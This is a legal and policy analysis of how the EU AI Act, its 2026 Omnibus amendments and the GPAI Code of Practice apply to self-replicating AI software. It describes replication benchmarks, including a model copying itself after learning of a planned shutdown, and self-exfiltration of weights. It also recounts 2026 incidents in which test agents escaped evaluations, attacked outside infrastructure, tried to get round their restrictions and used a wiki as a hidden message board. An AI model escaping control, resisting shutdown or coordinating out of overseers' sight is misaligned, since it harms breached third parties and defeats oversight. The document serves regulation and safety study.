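# Self-replicating software under EU law: what the AI Act and related laws cover, and where they are silent

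## Self-replicating software and how the AI Act assigns duties

Self-replicating software makes a working copy of itself on another machine or in another process. The best-known kind is the computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without a user's help, and worms are decades older than any law on artificial intelligence. Language models have added new ways for software to spread. A system that runs on such a model can write and carry out commands that copy files, including its own. A worm can use a model to decide what to do on each machine it reaches. A message can also spread through AI assistants that read it and pass it on.

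The European Union has no statute on self-replication, but several of its laws may apply to it. These include the Cyber Resilience Act on the security of digital products, a directive on attacks against information systems, and a directive on liability for defective products. This section starts with the most obvious candidate, the AI Act, in full the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Act fits self-replication awkwardly because it regulates products and their suppliers, and a program that copies itself may end up somewhere nobody supplied it.

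### What gets copied

Talk of "AI copying itself" runs together at least four different events.

An ordinary worm spreads by copying fixed code from one machine to another. The program file contains all of the worm's instructions, so a copy of the file is a complete copy of the worm.

A trained AI model, by contrast, consists of weights, the numbers that training produced. Copying the model means copying a file of these weights, which is often very large. The file does nothing by itself, but anyone who has it can run the model with software to load it and hardware with enough memory.

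An AI agent is a model plus ordinary software that sends it text, reads its replies and carries out the actions they specify, such as running a command or sending an email. This software is usually small and can be copied to a new machine while the model stays on its owner's server. Each copy then works only as long as that server keeps responding.

Finally, text can spread between machines without any program moving, because each machine already has the software it needs. An AI assistant that reads incoming mail may treat a sentence in a message as an instruction. If the instruction is to include the same sentence in the messages the assistant sends, an assistant that receives them may do the same.

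*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of how regulators define AI agents, objects to the wording of the G7 Code of Conduct, which warns of self-replicating models. It argues that a model "can only generate code scripts" that other, badly isolated software might then run. This is technically correct, since weights do not execute anything, but it settles less than the paper suggests. A program that contains a model and has permission to run commands can copy files, including the model's weights if it can read them. The objection does show that the system does the copying, not the model, which matters legally because the AI Act regulates systems and models in different chapters.

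Self-modification is distinct from self-replication. A system can change its own code, instructions, memory or weights after release without ever copying itself. It can also do both, with each copy differing slightly from the last, but a rule about change does not necessarily cover copying. The Act's main rule about change, on "substantial modification", concerns how a system has changed, not how many copies exist.

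Most copying is also welcome. Operators start more instances of a chatbot when demand rises, backup routines run overnight, and agents launch sub-agents to split up a task. A ban on all software that copies itself would outlaw much of cloud computing. At the level of files and processes, welcome copying can look the same as a worm spreading, but it is authorised because a responsible person set limits and the copies stay within them.

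### A law about products

According to RTR, the Austrian communications regulator, lawmakers modelled the Act's roles in many respects on existing product law, such as the rules on medical devices, and took its market terms from there too. This is why a duty normally requires an object that the Act covers, a person in one of the roles it names, and an event, usually a market event, that triggers the duty.

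*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines all three. The two kinds of object that matter here are AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

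The AI Act does not define "AI agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that this hardly matters for coverage, because an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. It adds that when an agent runs on another company's model, the law applies separately to the model, which has its own provider, and to the agent, which has its own provider and users. This distinction becomes important once agents start copying themselves. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, has since added the words "Agentic AI". They appear once, undefined, in a list of codes that helps authorities record which assessment bodies are competent for which technologies, and they create no duties.

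The two most important roles under the AI Act are provider and deployer. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. Both definitions cover only "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", which excludes software. An agent that sets up a copy of itself on a rented server is therefore not the provider of that copy, and the copy has no provider unless a human being or an organisation behind it meets the definition.

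The Act defines the market events more narrowly than everyday speech does. Placing on the market is the *first* making available of a system or model on the Union market, and making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Putting into service means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or for one's own use in the Union, for its intended purpose. If a program installs itself on a stranger's computer, it is hard to say that anyone supplied it, let alone commercially. Some duties do not depend on such an event. Deployers' duties arise from using a system, and the Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the Union when people in the Union use their system's output.

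EU lawmakers have come closest to discussing copies in a transitional rule. High-risk systems already on the market before the new rules apply get a grace period. In Recital 39 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council explain that this period also covers later "individual units" of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Eligibility depends on the date of the first unit. The drafters plainly had in mind a manufacturer shipping one unit after another, so the rule is weak evidence of how the law would treat a program that copies itself unasked. It still suggests that an exact copy would count as another unit of an existing product, while a copy that altered itself in the process would be harder to classify that way.

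Osmond and Jego think that the division between provider and deployer breaks down for agents. They imagine a business that takes an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, wraps it in a program that lets it act in a loop, and connects it to a live database. The definitions handle this case better than Osmond and Jego suggest. The business has developed an AI system, and if it puts that system into service under its own name, even for its own use, it is the system's provider, while the model keeps its original provider. Their objection is stronger if the agent then copies its surrounding program to a third party's machine, because nobody has put the new copy into service and nobody is obviously its provider or deployer.

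Article 2 of the AI Act, as it appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before release, except testing in real-world conditions, and systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Systems under free and open-source licences are excluded too, unless they are placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. An unreleased model in a company's laboratory can therefore be outside the Act even if it is among the most capable in the world.

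### Tiers and dates

For software that remains within the Act's scope, the tier determines how demanding the duties are. The Omnibus moved several dates, and the current timetable is below.

| Tier | What brings something into it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | A listed practice, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025; two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems by use (Annex III) | Use in a listed area, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
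| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | A safety function in, or identity with, a product that needs third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Direct contact with people, or synthetic content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older generative systems |
| General-purpose models (Chapter V) | The generality of the model; extra duties for systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |

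The two new bans concern AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*, which notes that the transparency duties still took effect on 2 August. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, adds that the extra months apply only to the marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market. General-purpose models fall into the extra "systemic risk" tier if their training took more than 10^25 computing operations or if the Commission designates them, as Nannini and colleagues summarise it.

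None of these tiers turns on whether software can copy itself. The prohibitions list practices, and the high-risk rules depend mostly on purpose. Transparency depends on contact with people and on synthetic content, the model rules on generality and capability. So a program can qualify as an AI system, multiply freely, and belong to no tier. That would not even be unusual. In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements under the Act. (Strictly, there is one general duty: every provider and deployer must support AI literacy among its staff. It concerns the people, not the program.)

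Enforcement also requires an operator to act against. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, now has exclusive charge of most systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. Under the Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, it can enter business premises, order access to a system, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. A recall also depends on an operator, because Article 3 defines it as returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it after it has been made "available to deployers". A copy on a hijacked computer has no deployer, since the computer's owner does not know it is there and is not using it under any authority.

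### Three worms and one definition

Whether a self-replicating program is an AI system depends on how it decides what to do. Three hypothetical worms illustrate this. The first follows rules that its author wrote out in full. The second sends a description of each machine it reaches to a language model on a remote server and follows the instructions it returns. The third carries a model with it.

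In its guidelines, the European Commission breaks the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) of the AI Act into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, possible adaptiveness after deployment, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment. It calls inference a "key, indispensable condition", relying on Recital 12, which separates AI from software that follows "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission approved the guidelines as a draft on 6 February 2025 and adopted them on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

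The worm with fixed rules meets every part of the AI Act's definition of an AI system except inference. It runs on machines, has a goal, affects its surroundings, and acts with less human involvement than any office chatbot. But the Commission excludes systems that work on fixed human-programmed rules without machine learning or logic-based inference. It also excludes classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches positions by a preset evaluation. A worm that checks what it has found and picks the matching routine from a stored list belongs with these excluded systems.

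However, the same guidelines count "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, along with expert systems and engines that draw conclusions from encoded facts. An author could give a worm a body of facts about networks and let it derive its own route from them. All its knowledge would come from a person, as in an early medical expert system, which the Commission treats as AI. But it would also search by preset rules, like the chess program, which the Commission does not treat as AI. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complains in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the guidelines add to the confusion they were meant to remove, and the complaint is fair for worms of this intermediate kind.

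The worm that consults a remote model is difficult to classify because it is unclear where the system begins and ends. The program on the infected machine does no inference of its own, and the model it consults does not spread. Together they meet every element of the definition, and there are good reasons to treat them as one system. The European Commission reads "machine-based" as covering all the hardware and software components that let a system function, and it asks for an assessment of the particular system's architecture. Neither point requires the components to run on the same machine. If they had to, many commercial chatbots would also fall outside the definition, since the application on the user's phone only passes text to a model elsewhere. The worm and the remote model together are therefore very probably an AI system.

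Two doubts remain about treating a worm that uses a remotely hosted model as an AI system. First, only the worm's own code replicates, and that code would not meet the definition by itself. If the company behind the model closes the account, thousands of copies stay in place without access to the model, and it is unclear whether they are still AI systems. The Commission accepts that the seven elements of the definition need not all be present in both the building phase and the use phase, but it did not have a severed connection in mind. Second, the model may have nothing to do with how the worm spreads. A worm could move between machines by fixed rules and use the model only to write convincing emails. It would still qualify as an AI system because it generates content by inference, even though the model plays no part in determining where it goes next.

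A worm that carries its own model is the easiest kind to classify. Inference takes place on each infected machine, every copy is complete, and no outside company can switch it off. The Commission's guidelines list language models as an example of machine learning, so a worm directed by one is an AI system. Doubt arises only for the simplest worms, because the Commission excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. A worm with a trivial learned component for ranking targets might be excluded for this reason. If the model inside the worm is general enough, it may count separately as a general-purpose model, with whoever first released it as its provider.

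The Act does not specify how many AI systems exist once such a worm has reached a thousand machines. The law firm Bristows discusses the nearest lawful case, an agent that delegates to sub-agents. It suggests that these are several systems if somebody places them on the market independently, and one system if they work only as internal components. That test is sensible for authorised copying, but it does not fit the worm, whose copies are neither placed on the market independently nor internal components.

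Whether the AI Act covers a worm has little to do with how dangerous it is. A worm that follows fixed rules is outside the Act altogether, though it can do as much damage as one that contains an AI model. Under criminal law, it does not matter whether a worm is intelligent.

### What a recital can do

No article of the AI Act mentions self-replication, and the Omnibus did not add one that does. The subject appears in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and give the legislature's reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on a private information site, states the standard position that a recital is not binding on its own, but courts and regulators use it to interpret the articles.

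A recital can decide a case, provided that an article contains a word for it to explain. For example, Article 3(1) contains no exception for rules written by humans, but it requires that a system "infers", and Recital 12 explains that word in a way that leaves ordinary worms outside the Act.

*Recital 110* of the AI Act, as the European Commission reproduces it, lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that international approaches have identified. It helps explain the term "systemic risk" in the rules on the most capable general-purpose models. A regulator can cite the recital when asking what the provider of such a model should have examined, but nobody can breach the recital itself. It also doesn't help against a program that involves no such model, because there is then no article for it to help interpret.

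### Three questions for any case

Whether the AI Act covers self-replicating software depends partly on whether the software is an AI system, a general-purpose model, both or neither. The answer can differ between what does the copying and what gets copied, as when a small program queries a remote model. The exclusions for research and for open-source systems also affect coverage. If the AI Act does not apply, another EU law may.

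It matters whether there is a responsible person whom an authority can reach, and what that person can still do. An authority can reach a provider with an office in Dublin, but not an anonymous author, who may be responsible. It can also reach the owner of an infected laptop, but that person is not responsible in the Act's sense. A company can close the account a worm uses to query the company's model, but it cannot recall weights that strangers have already downloaded.

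Even if the answer to the other two questions is yes, there may be no duty that applies to the copying itself. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants may have a known provider, a known employer using it and, from December 2027, the full set of high-risk duties. If it starts an unplanned copy of itself on another server, those duties still concern risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity in ranking applicants. The copying is a breach only if it causes one of those duties not to be met.

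## A frontier model able to copy itself

The AI Act applies most clearly to large commercial models. Such a model is clearly a general-purpose AI model, its provider is an identifiable company, and some of the provider's duties begin before release. If the company suspects that its next model, given tools and a network connection, could set up a working copy of itself on another machine, the Act obliges it to investigate. It is less clear what the company must do if the suspicion is correct.

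### Where the wording comes from

Recital 110 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, refers to "risks from models of making copies of themselves", or "self-replicating", and to models training other models. The EU's drafters took this awkward wording from an earlier text.

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models before release and to pay particular attention to a short list of dangers, including the capacity of models to copy themselves or "self-replicate". In October 2023 the G7 countries adapted the list for the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. They described this capacity as a risk and added the training of other models, in the words that the recital now uses.

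None of the three texts defines self-replication or sets a level at which it becomes unacceptable. This omission hardly mattered in 2023, when the item was a prompt for testers, but it matters more in a recital that helps determine the meaning of a legal term.

### From the recital to a duty

Since nobody can breach a recital, the duty has to come from the articles, and several of them must apply in turn.

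Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk. The voluntary code for providers of general-purpose models, reproduced in Zacherl's unofficial online edition, *Code of Practice* (2025), divides the definition into three essential characteristics. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and pass it on.

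A model spreading out of control could clearly do harm on that scale. But a copy on a hijacked server spreads outside the value chain, because no business passed it on. A court would probably overlook this, since Recital 110 lists self-copying as an example of systemic risk. The requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced models is a bigger obstacle. If much weaker models can also copy themselves, a provider can argue that the risk doesn't meet this requirement.

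Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model carries the extra duties if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This version shows the law as of 27 July 2026 and marks no change by the Omnibus. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations), unless the provider shows otherwise. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*, the count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run.

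A common rule of thumb gives a feel for the number. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (in effect, each weight) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches the line at about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25

This sum does not depend on what the model can do. Under the presumption, compute serves as a proxy for general capability, which in turn serves as a proxy for danger.

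Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, so a company that has planned a large training run may have to notify before the run ends. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. The Commission keeps a public list of the models in the class, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

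Copying itself in a test would not be enough for the Commission to designate a smaller model. Annex XIII contains the criteria for designation, and Recital 111 gives as examples the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output, autonomy and scalability, and access to tools. Copying is not among them, but autonomy and tool access are closely related to it, so a successful test would be useful evidence. The Commission would still have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and a weak model that copies itself under easy conditions would not meet that standard.

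The threshold may change. The Commission's overview, *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, describes it as "currently under review". LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists the review among that year's priorities, while work on the criteria for systemic risk became a lower priority. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the Code's safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers and had already warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 within a few years. Raising the threshold would return the class to the size they had in mind, but it would also remove the presumption from some models that can copy themselves.

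Article 55(1) imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces points (a) and (b). Point (a) requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour. Point (b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, "including their sources", from the development, marketing or use of the model. Point (c) concerns serious incidents, and point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

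No article mentions self-replication. Point (b), read with Recital 110, comes closest to a rule on it, because a provider that never considered whether its frontier model could copy itself would find it hard to claim that it had assessed the systemic risks and their sources. Point (d) is also relevant, since a model can copy its weights only if it can access them.

### What the Code asks a provider to do

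The two sentences of statute give engineers little detail. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, turns them into a procedure. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

A signatory first identifies the systemic risks of its model. It chooses some of these itself, but the Code requires it to include four. One is loss of control, which the Code describes as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Self-replication is one of several possible causes, along with deception, self-improvement and resistance to changes of goal. A separate appendix lists the capability to self-replicate among the sources of risk that a signatory must consider.

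This removes the difficulty with Article 3(65) for signatories, which cannot drop loss of control from their assessments by pointing out that weaker models also copy themselves.

Recital 110 lists copying separately from problems of control, whereas the Code treats it as one possible cause of them. If a stolen model spreads from server to server while a criminal group directs every copy, the provider has lost control but the group has not, so it is debatable whether this counts as "humans losing" control. The signatory could deal with the case under cyber offence, another of the four fixed risks, whose description mentions the scaling of attacks. It could also add the risk to its own list, but no provision requires it to treat replication as a danger in its own right.

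For each risk the signatory then writes scenarios and evaluates the model. The rules on evaluation are the most exacting part of the chapter:

- The testers must draw out the model's full abilities, with tools and computing power at least equal to what a relevant misuser would have.
- They must guard against a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms.
- They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.
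- Independent outside evaluators must test the model as well, unless the company searched early and found none who qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

That last exception is wider than it looks, because a model can serve as the reference for comparison if it was on the market before the Code appeared, provided the company knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model must closely match the reference in capabilities and safeguards, so a model that advances the frontier should not qualify. But a company could claim the exception for a modest update by comparing it with an older model that no outsider ever tested for replication.

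The company also defines risk tiers in advance. These are levels of danger, and they are compulsory for loss of control. They must be measurable, be defined in terms of capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, adds a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company may not proceed with development, release or use until further safeguards make it acceptable. Its report to the AI Office must include this reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which it would fail.

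The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code divides responsibility for risk within a company into oversight, ownership, support and assurance. This division is useful for replication because the team that wants to release the model should not be the only one checking whether it can copy itself outside the company's systems.

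The security commitments come closest to covering the act of copying. While weights are unreleased, a signatory must keep a register of every device and location that stores them, and set up alerts for when anyone copies them to an unmanaged device. It must also encrypt the weights in storage and in transit as appropriate. The Code lists models as possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees, and calls for isolated environments around models to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, which is a model accessing its own weights or moving them out of secure storage. A signatory can replace these measures with others that achieve the same ends.

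The security commitment does not cover a model less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, and it ends once the company publishes the weights. Both limits make sense against theft, because a thief could download the same model or a better one for free. They are less reassuring against self-replication, because publishing a model's weights removes the hardest obstacle to its copying itself.

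### Who signed

The Commission's list of signatories has 21 companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as it had announced it would (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), but that is the chapter that matters for replication. Meta refused to sign, although it was one of the seven companies that had promised the White House two years earlier to watch for self-replication. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Meta's reason was the Code's restrictions on innovation. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are not on the list either.

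A provider that refuses to sign the code of practice must still comply with Article 55. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. This makes compliance less predictable. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

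A company that stays outside the Code can argue that copying is not specific to the most advanced models and is therefore not a systemic risk. The argument is weak in light of Recital 110, but no court has ruled on it. Signatories do not gain immunity in return for giving up this argument, because under the Code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### What a replication test measures

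All of this rests on the evaluation, so it matters what an evaluation of self-replication can find out.

In December 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, the first widely discussed result. The researchers gave an open-weight model from Meta and another from Alibaba a program for running commands and told them to replicate. Meta's model produced a live, separate copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%.

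The sequel, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), extended the test to 32 models. It defines self-replication as creating a running, separate copy with the same functions on a device the system can access. The copy must keep running if the original stops. To replicate, a system had to log in to a service that allocated a new machine, transfer its weights and surrounding program, install and start the model, and then start the agent. The researchers gave no step-by-step instructions and deliberately left some required packages off the installation list. A trial succeeded if both the model and the agent were running on the new machine and answered a message.

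Of the 32 systems, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two succeeded in 70% of their trials. A model from Alibaba with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30%. Systems with higher general ability, as measured by a public benchmark, tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.694 between benchmark score and success rate.

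The main finding is sound: current software can carry out the whole sequence without a person choosing the steps, and could do so with models from 2024. The percentages are less reliable because each system had only ten trials. A system that would succeed once in five attempts has about an 11% chance of failing all ten, so some of the 21 failures may be due to chance. The Alibaba model that reached 90% in December was also one of the 32 systems, none of which exceeded 70%, which suggests that results depend heavily on the set-up. Some passages in the paper also give nine successful systems instead of eleven.

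The larger objection is to how much the researchers supplied. They told the system to replicate, gave it valid login details, let it read its own weights, and had a machine with a suitable graphics processor waiting. No one was defending against it. This is closer to a test of system administration, at a level a competent administrator would pass, than a test of escape. Pan and colleagues also report successful runs in harsher conditions, including some in which a system working on another task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself without an explicit instruction. These runs show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

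The Fudan researchers chose open-weight models because an agent whose model stays on a company's server cannot make an independent copy. A typical commercial model does stay there, so to copy itself it would first have to get its weights off the company's machines. The Fudan result also leaves out this step.

RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, measures how well AI models can replicate themselves. It divides replication into obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, replicating onto new computers and persisting there for long periods. The researchers tested five frontier models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest variants counted. Models could rent computers from cloud companies and extract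 weights protected by simple defences, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. RepliBench concludes that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

The scores record whether a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model can score 50% on a task even if it fails about 93% of the time on any single try. That may be a reasonable measure for a program that can keep trying unnoticed, but it is a poor one where the first failed identity check alerts somebody. Passing the parts separately is also easier than passing them in a row. A model that completed each of four independent stages half the time would complete all four about 6% of the time.

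Evaluations of this kind can also underestimate a model. Earlier tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that their models could do only a few of the sub-tasks. Pan and colleagues argue that the companies had not drawn out what the models could do, and had published too little about the surrounding software for anyone to check. The Code's rules on drawing out a model's abilities are aimed at this problem. Both benchmarks are now old. Their methods remain useful, but their scores are no guide to the models that companies are releasing in 2026.

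The two designs help interpret the awkward phrase in Article 3(65). Alibaba says it trained this generation of models on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, its 14-billion-parameter model would have taken about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the threshold. The ability to copy itself on request, with everything provided, is therefore not specific to frontier models, but the ability to take its own weights from a guarded data centre, pay for computers and stay unnoticed for weeks plausibly is. A provider that tests only for copying on request learns little about its model's systemic risk.

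### Thresholds that developers set and dropped

Several developers had made replication a formal threshold before the AI Act required anything of them. Pan and colleagues report that OpenAI classed self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk in its first Preparedness Framework, and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had similar categories. Anthropic called its category "autonomous replication and adaptation".

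All three companies later dropped their specific thresholds for replication. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its threshold with a checkpoint for autonomous work in general, which would prompt further evaluation but not automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework included a critical level for a model able to rent hardware and run more copies of itself on it, but the February 2025 revision removed that level. In April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the categories it tracked with fixed thresholds to a group of research topics.

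There is a decent case for this. The Fudan experiments suggest that a bare replication threshold is easy to cross under friendly conditions, and a threshold that a 14-billion-parameter model can cross is of little use. The three companies kept or introduced thresholds for automating AI research, and a model that can do a researcher's job can surely install software on a rented server. But a model might be good enough at intrusion and administration to spread widely while being too mediocre a researcher to cross a research threshold.

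The Code does not reverse the change. Signatories need measurable tiers for loss of control, but they may define those tiers by research ability or skill at evading oversight and treat replication as a background factor. In July 2026, OpenAI described how its safety work aligns with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). A company can align its safety work with the Code without committing to stop at any particular level of replication.

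### Who decides what is acceptable

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the EU has sufficient tools against AI systems that get out of control, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). She argues that the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission named loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

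She is right that the subject is covered for frontier providers in the systemic-risk class. The company has to look for the capability, guard the weights and account for its decision. But it also writes the standard by which it judges the result. Neither Article 55 nor the Code contains a success rate, a list of forbidden behaviours or any other fixed test for when a self-replicating model is too dangerous to sell. The Code even accepts an estimate of risk in words, such as "moderate".

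A provider could define its highest tier as a model that can take its own weights from a defended data centre and survive without help for a month. It could then release a model that can do the same but survives for less than a month. If the provider had justified the tier, included a safety margin and described its safeguards, it would be hard to identify a commitment it had broken.

Defenders of this approach can reply that safety regulation often works this way. The company knows its product, proposes the criteria and defends them before an authority that can disagree. Fixed numbers would also become outdated, as the compute threshold has. This defence depends on how firm the authority is, and there are some signs that it will be firm. The AI Office will accept "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and on strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro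 zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Such clauses let a company judge its model by how much it adds to dangers that other models already pose. This restriction is important for replication because models that can copy themselves are already available for download, so the developer of almost any new model could claim that it adds very little. The AI Office has also begun to use its powers, issuing binding requests for information on safety, security and outside evaluation at the end of August 2026, as described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

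The Act does not prohibit self-replication as such, and a prohibition on the capability would be hard to write because the skills that Pan and colleagues tested are the same ones an agent uses to deploy a customer's software to a new server. A model that could not copy files, install packages and start a service would be unable to replicate itself, but it would also be of little use to a programmer. The law can more sensibly regulate access to the weights, the limits on what an agent may do, and the response when it exceeds them. The Code covers access to the weights in some detail.

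A provider breaks the law if it releases a frontier model without properly examining it, even if the model never copies itself. If a provider complies in full and the model copies itself soon afterwards, the copies would keep running while the AI Office reviewed whether the assessment had been good enough.

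## Test incidents of 2026 involving unreleased models

AI companies run new models for weeks or months before releasing them, often with tools, access to a network and instructions to attack practice targets. A model that copies itself out of a company's control may well do so at this stage. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each acknowledged that their models reached other organisations' computers during internal work. These incidents started the first serious argument about whether the AI Act applies before release.

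### What happened

In July, OpenAI's agents left the environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. This suggests that the agents were instances started for the evaluation, not copies that the models had made. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) describes two models that generated more than 700 agents, which makes it sound as if the models had copied themselves.

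Four security researchers found a longer but less intrusive episode, in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, as a message board from 11 May to 2 July. According to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, the agents stored results there, exchanged links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some also tried to get round their own restrictions and to exploit weaknesses in the site. The researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, or about 280 edits a day. Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* reports that OpenAI accepted that its agents had used wikis as improvised message boards but disputed some of the researchers' interpretations.

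The facts are less settled for RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Independent researchers say that OpenAI's agents targeted it in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and fetched public information, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

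Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its tests and found that three versions of its Claude model had entered the systems of three organisations. It attributed this to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, that had left the models connected to the internet, and it denied that Claude had tried to escape (quoted in Știrile ProTV, *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*). Anadolu Agency reported in July that one of the models, Mythos 5, had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a security test.

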